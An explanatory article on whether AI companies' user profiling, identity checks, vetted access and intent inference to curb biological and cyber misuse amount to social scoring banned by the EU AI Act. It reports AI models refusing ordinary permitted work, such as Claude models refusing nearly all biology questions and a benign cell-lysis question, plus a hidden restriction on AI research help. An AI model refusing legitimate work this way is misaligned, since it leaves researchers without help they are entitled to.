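# When user profiling to prevent AI misuse becomes prohibited social scoring

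## Why might preventing AI misuse count as social scoring?

Social scoring means evaluating or classifying people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, forbids companies and public bodies to supply or use AI systems that do this when the score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Its drafters were thinking mainly of governments that grade their citizens, but the companies that run large AI models increasingly check who their users are, record what they do, and infer from those records who may be dangerous. They do this to stop people from using their models to build weapons or break into computer systems. These measures can look much like prohibited social scoring because they also classify people by their behaviour over time.

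Suppose a microbiologist at a European university uses an AI assistant for her work. Over several weeks she asks it how certain pathogens infect cells, how long they survive outside the body and how the immune system responds to them. The provider's automated system analyses these conversations together with her account details and flags her as a biosecurity risk. From then on, the provider answers her with a weaker model without telling her, and she notices only that the answers have got worse.

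Most parts of this invented case have real counterparts. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic later explained that it had expected many false positives (harmless users flagged as dangerous) and had accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes a molecular biologist asking six models how saponin, a plant compound, breaks open mammalian cells, a step in analysing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the other five, including its own predecessor, answered.

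The secrecy in the microbiologist's case is less typical. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 displayed a notice when it redirected questions about biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic at first hid a different restriction, on help with developing advanced AI, which it estimated affected about 0.03% of traffic. After AI researchers protested, the company apologised and made that restriction visible too, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. These safeguards all responded to what someone had asked, whereas the company in the invented case reaches a conclusion about the microbiologist herself and applies it to everything she asks afterwards.

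### Why companies look at the user

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Someone who asks how a virus evades the immune system may be designing a vaccine or hoping to defeat one. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a set of test questions for AI models that takes this problem into account. Models should refuse some of the questions no matter who asks, and should always answer another 144, which are harmless even when they touch on risky topics. They should refuse a further 149 questions to the general public but answer them for verified researchers. A filter that checks only the text of a question cannot treat these two groups differently, so it must either refuse the researchers too or answer everyone.

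Checking each request separately can also miss misuse, because someone can split a dangerous project into twenty requests that each look innocent. The pattern then appears only in the account's history.

Working in a laboratory does not guarantee a user access, however, and a company may close an account without having concluded that its holder meant any harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. All five biological cases involved researchers, and the company banned the associated accounts, as Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported. Yet Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as saying of these scientists,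 "We do not assert that they intended harm."

These measures include know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice from banking in which a company verifies who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before or during service. Under vetted access, the company gives a more capable or less restricted model only to people or organisations that have passed a check. The microbiologist, for instance, might get the stronger model by proving her university post. Intent inference means estimating from a user's requests and account signals whether they mean to cause harm. Account-level enforcement means warning, restricting, suspending or banning an account because of its history, as distinct from refusing one request. In the example, the company used intent inference and then account-level enforcement, without ever asking the microbiologist who she was.

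### From a risk flag to a score

EU law does not define a score, but Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* describes how an organisation typically builds one. For example, a lender gathers data on past borrowers and separates those who repaid from those who did not. It looks for the combination of characteristics that best distinguishes the two groups, and weights each characteristic by how well it predicts repayment. The lender then scores each new applicant on these characteristics and grants the loan if the score passes a threshold.

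The closest concept in EU law is profiling. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or reliability, or to predict their behaviour.

The microbiologist's flag closely fits this pattern. The company used software to estimate, from her questions and account details, how likely she was to misuse the model, and changed her service once the estimate passed a threshold. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat a ranking or a label as a score, as well as a number, so a database entry marking her account as "elevated risk" could be enough. An identity check alone is less likely to count, because confirming her employer doesn't predict what she will do.

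Unlike a lender, which can learn from thousands of past defaults, an AI company presumably knows of very few users who set out to make a biological weapon. Its estimate of a user's risk must therefore rely more on how suspicious the user's questions look.

### How the AI Act sorts uses of AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It prohibits the practices in the highest risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI that generates non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, are lawful but subject to duties that include risk management and human oversight. Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and the Act leaves the many remaining systems unregulated.

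Scoring appears at several of these levels. Credit scoring is high-risk and therefore permitted under conditions, while scoring for advertising, in Genicot's view, falls outside the Act altogether. He argues that the border between permitted and prohibited scoring is far from clear, because no score is inherently "social". An organisation can use a score lawfully for one purpose and break the ban by using it for another. If he is right, how an AI company uses its risk flag matters more than whether the flag is sensibly engineered.

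The ban applies to both providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The relevant AI system in the example is the software that rates users, not the assistant that the microbiologist talks to. The company built and runs that software, so it is probably both a provider and a deployer. A head office in California would not exempt the company, because the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU.

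Much of the available interpretation of the ban comes from the European Commission's non-binding Guidelines of February 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission itself describes its examples as merely indicative and calls for a case-by-case assessment. The Guidelines and the scholarship are also not fully independent of each other, because Genicot shared a draft of his article with the Commission team in August 2024 and notes that the Guidelines reproduce some of his statements directly. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, no authority has yet announced any enforcement action under the social scoring ban.

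### China's Social Credit System

The legislators wanted to set the EU apart from China. In 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU's Commissioner for the Internal Market, explained the proposed ban on social scoring by saying that "China uses it to control individuals". Genicot quotes this as an explicit acknowledgement of the Chinese model.

The plan behind this image dates from June 2014. The State Council's *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014) set 2020 as the date by which China's central government wanted credit records to cover the entire society, with agencies sharing information and "mechanisms to encourage keeping trust and punish breaking trust". Credit here meant much more than the ability to repay a loan. The planners complained of food scandals, tax evasion, counterfeit goods and academic misconduct, and wanted "sincerity dossiers" on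 civil servants.

But they did not order a score for every citizen. In *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), Jeremy Daum found no mention of a social credit score in the plan or in any other high-level legal document. He described a system of three largely separate parts: financial credit reporting of the kind many countries have, blacklists for people and firms that break the law, and moral education about honesty.

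The blacklists carry the serious penalties. When a regulator blacklists a firm for a grave violation, authorities in unrelated fields add penalties under agreements between agencies. In Daum's example, a company blacklisted for selling tainted food has the listing held against it when it applies to run a securities business. The best-known list belongs to the Supreme People's Court, which since 2013 has published the names of people who refuse to comply with court rulings. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, reports that the court has had them blocked from buying airline tickets, high-speed rail tickets and luxury goods. According to a 2019 report on China Services Info, 60 government entities had agreed to help punish defaulters through dozens of restrictions, and in three years they had blocked defaulters from taking 19.41 million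 flights. The court now reports that the number of people on the list has fallen since 2024.

Some Chinese cities did score individuals. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports local schemes in 19 of about 330 cities and examines one closely. In 2019, this city of a million people started every adult at 1,000 points. Of its 389 scoring rules, 124 rewarded behaviour and 265 punished it. A resident could offset the penalty for abusing a family member with 300 hours of volunteering. Top scorers received discounts on their heating bills, and people in the lowest class faced police monitoring.

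It is less clear how much of this survives. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the research institute MERICS, reports that the central authorities had turned against such pilots by 2019 and declared that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. He argues that the remaining schemes work like airline loyalty programmes and that few people use them. The Stanford brief is slightly at odds with that account, since its model city deducted points during the pandemic from people who went without a mask. But neither source supports the idea of a single national score, and the central government has not since created one. In March 2025 it issued new guidelines that extend the system to "all types of entities", as gov.cn announced, but Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reports that these still contain no universal score for every person.

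So the EU wrote its ban against a system that China mostly never built. But the wording also covers penalties that follow a person from one area of life into others, which China does have. The Commission originally proposed banning social scoring only by public authorities. The European data protection authorities suggested extending the ban to private organisations, and the Council and the Parliament agreed, as Genicot recounts. Without that change, the microbiologist could not use the ban to argue against an AI company.

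Scoring breaks the ban if it meets either of two tests. It meets the unrelated-context test if it leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the person's data came from. It meets the disproportionality test if it leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour or its gravity. For the microbiologist, the first test depends largely on where the company got its information about her and where the flag affects how she is treated. The second depends largely on whether several weeks of questions about pathogens justified giving her a weaker model.

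## How do identity checks and vetted access to AI models work?

The company in the microbiologist's case could have asked her who she was before it judged her questions. Several AI companies now ask this of some users, and their checks can cover whether a user is a real person, whether she is qualified, and whether she is trustworthy. A passport can show that she is real, and a university post or professional certificate can show that she is qualified, but none of these shows that she is trustworthy. To judge that, a company has to predict what she will do, and only this prediction comes close to a social score. Companies often combine all three checks in one application and give a single decision, so a rejected applicant may not know which check she failed.

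### OpenAI's organisation verification

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations that build its models into their own software through its programming interface (API). IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reported that someone at the organisation had to submit a government ID from a supported country, and that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a "small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies. The 90-day limit presumably made it harder for one person to replace a closed account with several new ones.

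OpenAI has since expanded the check and may now verify the business, the person or both, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official records. A person photographs a physical, unexpired ID and may also have to take a selfie. Most of this only establishes that the business and the person exist. But the business review may also include "compliance or risk screening". OpenAI doesn't define this term, and the screening could extend to judging whether a customer is trustworthy.

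An organisation that fails the identity check keeps the access it already had. OpenAI will not manually override the result or give details of the decision, and it offers a retry or an appeal only in some cases.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's vetted access programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, now runs under the name Daybreak. Defenders often have to do what attackers do, such as writing code that exploits a flaw to prove the flaw is real. OpenAI's models refuse many such requests from ordinary users but fewer from approved users. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and is the only tier individuals can apply for. Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on systems, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network.

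OpenAI requires an individual applicant to be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before verifying her identity, she must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and account recovery by email. She must also register a physical security key, a small device holding a credential that nobody can copy to another machine. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that Persona, an outside company, then handles the verification, which combines a government ID check and know-your-customer (KYC) checks with "trust signals" such as the health of her device. OpenAI then decides whether to approve her.

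Reports differ on when the security key became compulsory. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026) announced that individuals using the most capable cyber models would need the new setting from 1 June, but did not yet require a physical key. Biometric Update later gave 1 September as the date for the key. OpenAI's help pages give existing users until 1 October 2026.

Organisations go through a different process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, a business check by Persona and then OpenAI's own "eligibility and suitability checks".

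The effect of approval depends on the model. OpenAI gives Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps its standard safeguards for them on its newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Red organisations also get fewer refusals on Astra and can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model closed to everyone else. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. Even after approval, the safeguards stay in place until someone switches Daybreak on.

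OpenAI bases its decision on identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. These criteria cover all three questions and add a fourth about the applicant's usefulness. An honest and competent person could be refused access because OpenAI thinks someone else would put it to better use.

A rejected applicant can still use ChatGPT, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. The programme is unavailable in some regions. OpenAI has also removed some approved Blue users after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission.

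For biology, OpenAI runs a separate programme that requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The microbiologist could probably meet these conditions through her university, but someone doing the same work independently would struggle to meet them.

### Anthropic's identity checks

In 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". The user photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Persona runs these checks too, and stores the images on its own systems. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can look at the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

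Someone whose check fails can try again with a better photograph or another document, and can then ask Anthropic to review the case. Anthropic may still ban an account after verification, for example for repeated policy violations, and the holder can appeal. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location and being underage as grounds for a ban.

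Anthropic promises to use the verification data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and not to train its models. By that description, the check does not itself profile or score anyone, but it can make profiling more powerful. Forrester expects it to give Anthropic "easier and more accurate user correlation and activity tracking". Once a company knows that two accounts belong to the same person, it can combine their histories and use both in any later estimate of risk.

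### One model, two versions

Anthropic's vetted access mostly determines which safeguards apply to a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most Claude applications an older model answers the requests these safeguards flag (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology). Organisations that want Mythos, the less restricted version, must apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

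The split began in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic at first kept biologists' professional work on its weaker Opus models while it built an access programme with the US government. Now that a programme exists, the microbiologist could use it to show that her questions are part of her job.

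Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, although the November announcement mentions only organisations.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | What Anthropic wants to see | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | Two days |
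| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Also proof of skill, such as certified testers or a redacted test report | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also authority to test such systems and an account of what the tier below prevents | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

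Most of this evidence concerns qualifications. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it meets four criteria, none of which require judging anyone's character: it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show recent work for a client.

In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said that when deciding whether to refuse access, it also considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A firm can therefore be refused because of the country it works in, however good its staff are. This is a judgement about trust, but it rests more on the firm's circumstances than on its employees' conduct.

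Refusal has milder consequences at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A rejected applicant keeps access to the general models and any lower tier it qualified for, and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### The June 2026 order on foreign nationals

Governments can also restrict who gets access. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, whether they were in the country or abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. DW reported that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company understood that the government was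 worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order had not required this. But Anthropic could not reliably apply a rule about nationality in real time, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The company later restored access to Fable 5.

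The order excluded people by legal status without predicting their behaviour, so it was far from a social score. But it showed how little an AI company may know about its users. If governments issue more such orders, companies will have a reason to record everyone's nationality, which their current identity checks would not always establish. Anthropic, for instance, accepts driving licences, which usually don't state citizenship.

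### Proposals for wider customer checks

The idea of applying KYC to AI predates these programmes. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed it for companies that rent out computing power, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would require these companies to verify customers who buy large amounts of advanced computing, report high-risk ones and refuse those the government considers a concern. The scheme was aimed at developers who train powerful models and would not have covered people who only use chatbots. Egan and Heim conceded that it would miss smaller models that already raised concerns about biochemical weapons, but they thought a threshold low enough to catch every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful.

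*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) called KYC "particularly promising" for AI tools that help design biological molecules. If developers kept these tools on their own servers, they could check users before giving them access and cut off anyone who misused the tools.

In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) turned this idea into a detailed three-tier scheme. They argue that software can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so a company that runs a protein-design tool should also ask whether it trusts the user.

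Under the scheme, a researcher first applies through her university or employer, which confirms her identity and role and vouches for the proposed work. The company running the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts and sets stricter requirements for them when a tool is more dangerous. For example, it might ask whether an institution has a biosafety committee. The company refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws. Independent researchers and small firms need an established institution to sponsor them.

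The next step is output screening, in which software compares each design with known pathogens and flags close matches. The company may freeze a flagged design while a person reviews it. For example, when a design resembles an influenza protein, the reviewer lets the user continue if she has said that she is developing a flu vaccine. The design would be investigated more closely if she had said that she studies mitochondrial genomes.

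In the last tier, the company monitors users' behaviour over time for patterns that don't fit their declared research, such as repeated flags, and reviews a user once enough signals have accumulated. Feldman and colleagues say a human must make any decision to suspend or revoke access, together with the user's institution where possible.

Vouching mainly establishes that someone is real and qualified. Monitoring is much closer to scoring, because signals accumulate against a named person until they pass a threshold. But monitoring also compares the person's behaviour with their declared purpose, which gives the reviewer a firmer basis for judgment than a general impression that their questions look suspicious.

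Two other parts of the scheme are harder to defend. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further signal of risk. But a university might refuse because it has no time for the paperwork or never sponsors outsiders, and neither reason reflects on the researcher. Companies would also share exclusion lists, limited to standard categories such as confirmed misrepresentation, so that someone who loses access to one tool can't simply move to another. But a mistake by one company could shut a scientist out of much of her field, and the scheme leaves each operator to design its own appeals process. The lists bear some resemblance to China's blacklists, which can stop people from flying, although the penalty here would be limited to biological AI.

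Every such scheme also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that none of these safeguards can be enforced once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer without an identity check. Feldman and colleagues accept this limit, and add that a hostile state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people.

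### Are the checks worth their costs?

The best argument for vetted access is that it lets companies help people they would otherwise have to refuse. Without it, a company cannot safely answer the SecureBio questions meant only for verified researchers, or give a security team the working exploit code it needs to test a fix.

Checks also make users accountable. Feldman and colleagues point out that monitoring without verified identities can't show who was responsible for misuse. Bans are also more effective if the person can't open a new account, and someone who has shown a passport may be less likely to attempt misuse. How much misuse this prevents is less clear. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's original check was a "baby step" and that relying on it alone would create a false sense of security.

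Identity checks first exclude people without the right documents. Both companies reject digital IDs and temporary paper ones. OpenAI accepts only documents from countries it supports, though it also takes residence permits, which should help some migrants. People with acceptable documents can fail the checks too. In *Organization could not be verified*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a paying customer says that a passport, a driving licence and a national ID card all failed, apparently because the verification link kept expiring. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical card and then found that the organisation could not try again. In a third thread, *Organization Verification Policy*, someone asks whether Russian documents are acceptable and gets no firm answer. A few complaints can't show how common these problems are, but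 they do show that a clerical failure can block someone's access just as a finding that they are dangerous would.

Storing ID documents also creates a risk of leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so one serious breach there could expose customers of both. The evidence of past leaks is weak. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* mentions online discussions of an earlier exposure of ID images "in another context" but gives no details. A leak could still do lasting harm, because people can't change their face the way they can change a password. TechRadar also found that some Claude users worried the company would use their data for other purposes, despite its assurances.

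Identity checks also take away anonymity. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and many would be less frank if their passport were attached to the conversation. Losing anonymity is riskier for journalists and political dissidents, whom OpenAI named among those at increased risk of digital attacks when it introduced Advanced Account Security. That setting doesn't itself require an ID, but a dissident who also wants the cyber tools must both secure their account and verify their name.

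How much these drawbacks matter depends on what the check controls. Someone who refuses to show a passport for Daybreak loses some specialised help but keeps the ordinary service. Asking for a passport before a user can do anything is harder to justify. Forrester notes that a request to summarise a sports team's strategy does not need a high level of identity assurance. Yet OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* tells ordinary users that the company may occasionally ask for a government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services, and that it makes no exceptions.

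The person using a verified account may also not be the person who was verified, because accounts can be stolen or bought. A physical security key makes theft much harder, but it can't stop the owner from handing over access. Litan concluded that companies also need user profiling and behavioural analytics to notice when someone else has taken over an account. Anthropic already monitors vetted users, requiring nearly everyone in its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

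## How do companies infer intent from a user's history, and how often are they wrong?

Most people who use an AI model have never verified their identity with its developer, so the company has to infer whether they mean harm mainly from their conversations and account activity. Software first scores individual messages. These scores accumulate on the account, and at some point other software or a person reviews the whole account and the company decides whether to act.

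### Screening a single message

A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, such as harmful and harmless. It often produces a probability, and the company chooses the threshold at which the system reacts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also stops more harmless questions. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes this trade-off as inherent to detection.

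OpenAI screens conversations in two stages, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September. First, a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model trained to reason about safety determines what kind of threat the answer might pose and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors GPT-6 Astra's internal activity while it writes. If that activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check confirms or rules out the danger.

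Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models. In its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the company called these checks "deliberately conservative". *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that at launch the testing firm Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of both cybersecurity and biology questions. In a separate test, Fable 5 refused about 35% of long tasks. Anthropic has since been trying to make the checks more precise.

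SecureBio used biology test questions to measure how often OpenAI's models answer dangerous requests and refuse harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2% of the first group but answered 99% of the second. Astra therefore stopped more dangerous requests but refused harmless ones nearly five times as often. People with everyday questions would presumably meet far fewer refusals.

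A wrong refusal costs the user one answer. It can cost her more if the company keeps the result and counts it against her.

### Why companies look at history

Companies keep such results mainly to catch harmful projects that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. OpenAI assumes that an attacker can spread the steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", so even the full history of one account may not reveal the whole project.

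A user's history is especially useful when a project takes a long time. *Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how OpenAI and experts mapped the ways someone might misuse AI in biology and concluded that building a biological weapon would require weeks or months of sustained use of the model. OpenAI therefore looks for prolonged patterns of misuse instead of trying to block every question that could be dangerous. It can tolerate missing a single bad answer if it notices the project before the user has finished.

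Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* similarly argues that computer espionage and data extortion campaigns become visible only when the company's classifiers can look across many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps Fable and Mythos conversations for at least 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Under its *Covered Models* policy, some of these customers can temporarily use Fable without this retention. The company is building an alternative that would let them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

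A user's record can also count in her favour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes "factoring in a range of account trust signals" as one way to block fewer legitimate requests. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests that detection systems could adjust their sensitivity based on a user's history. A biologist with two years of harmless use might then get an answer that a new user would not, even though the new user may be just as harmless and only lacks a history with the company.

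### From flags to a judgement about a person

OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds in its monitoring systems. It looks for signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes", such as repeated attempts to get practical help that its policies forbid. It uses various signals to assess an account's overall potential for misuse, but does not publish the thresholds or the weight it gives each signal.

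Escalation is an unreliable sign of intent because legitimate research escalates too. A microbiologist might begin with general questions about how a respiratory virus infects cells and end by asking why her own experiment with it failed. OpenAI lists troubleshooting such an experiment among the kinds of help it restricts for ordinary users, so her questions would look more suspicious as her project progressed.

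Some users have histories with AI companies they have never dealt with directly. Many people reach a company's models through another firm's app, and that firm may have thousands of users on one account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company warns such firms when violations across the account reach a threshold. OpenAI lets these firms attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest. This is fairer to the other users, but it allows OpenAI to build a record on someone who may not know they are using its model.

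In October 2025, Anthropic kept flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven, according to an archived copy of its page *How long do you store my data*. *How long do you store personal data*, an older Anthropic page, gives the same periods. A score could therefore be kept for five years after the conversation behind it was deleted, when nobody could check whether the classifier had misread the user.

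Reviewers can't read every conversation on a flagged account, so companies also use AI to condense them. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can expose activities that are harmful only in aggregate, such as click farms, which generate fake traffic to websites or advertisements. Anthropic also tells the system to flag plainly harmful uses that nobody listed in advance, and people then review the most worrying cases. *Clio* (2024) describes a related Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and has revealed coordinated misuse that was not visible in any single conversation.

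OpenAI also gives summaries to the model that answers the user. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier conversations when it detects signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation that would otherwise look harmless. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but the company may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

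In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% where a user might harm others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The effect of the inaccuracies on users is unclear, because an average of 4.34 could come from many small errors or a few serious ones, such as mistaking a novelist's plot for the novelist's own intentions. Such an error would do more damage than a misread message, because it would influence how the model interprets everything the user asks while the summary lasts.

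Companies also look for links between accounts. When OpenAI bans someone for planning violence, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A shared payment card could help connect two accounts, although OpenAI does not mention payment data when describing this process. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that reports from other users can also start an investigation.

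Linked accounts can provide strong evidence of intent. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* quotes OpenAI as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* reports that one group OpenAI found had used several ChatGPT accounts to run a dating scam against Indonesian men. The group had the model write advertisements for a fake dating service and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Few innocent people would make that combination of requests. Dual-use questions about pathogens are much weaker evidence of intent.

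### What happens to a flagged user

How much human review an account gets depends on the company and the kind of risk. For possible violence, OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. For biology and cybersecurity, it says that an account that reaches a threshold may go to a deeper automated review, and to a person only "in certain cases". OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* similarly describes automated review first and human review when needed. At Anthropic, no employee can read retained business conversations by default. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can be given access, and the company logs each time they use it.

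If OpenAI decides to act, it can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or ask the user to apply for vetted access. It can also cut off access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, and in more serious cases it suspends or bans the account. When it sees an imminent and credible risk of violence, it tells the police.

OpenAI has also trained Astra to switch to a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher risk, which *Safety overview* (2026) describes as "users flagged as potentially high risk". In this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. OpenAI trained a similar setting for biology. This is close to the hypothetical case of the microbiologist, because the same question can get a different answer depending on the company's opinion of the person asking.

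Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and remove the extra filtering after a period with few or no violations. But a more sensitive filter will also flag more harmless messages. If Anthropic counts those flags as violations, a specialist could stay under the stricter filter just by doing her job.

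Users can help correct such mistakes only if they know about them. Anthropic made its hidden restriction on AI research visible in June 2026, and explained in a statement reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog that visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them for weaknesses. The company had believed that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and produce very few false positives, but now called hiding the restriction "the wrong tradeoff". The errors of a hidden safeguard are also hard to measure, because users don't complain about restrictions they haven't noticed.

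### Age prediction in ChatGPT

Age prediction is the clearest working example of a company classifying users by their behaviour. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would estimate whether each consumer account belonged to someone under 18. The model uses the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active and how they use the service over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. None of these signals is misconduct, and a user may be classified as under 18 partly because of the hours when they are active.

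If the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay and some other content, but the account stays open. Predictions can change, so an adult who has used the full service for months may be moved to the teenage version. OpenAI then sends her an email and a prompt to verify her age, which she can do through Persona with a selfie or an identity document, depending on the country. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

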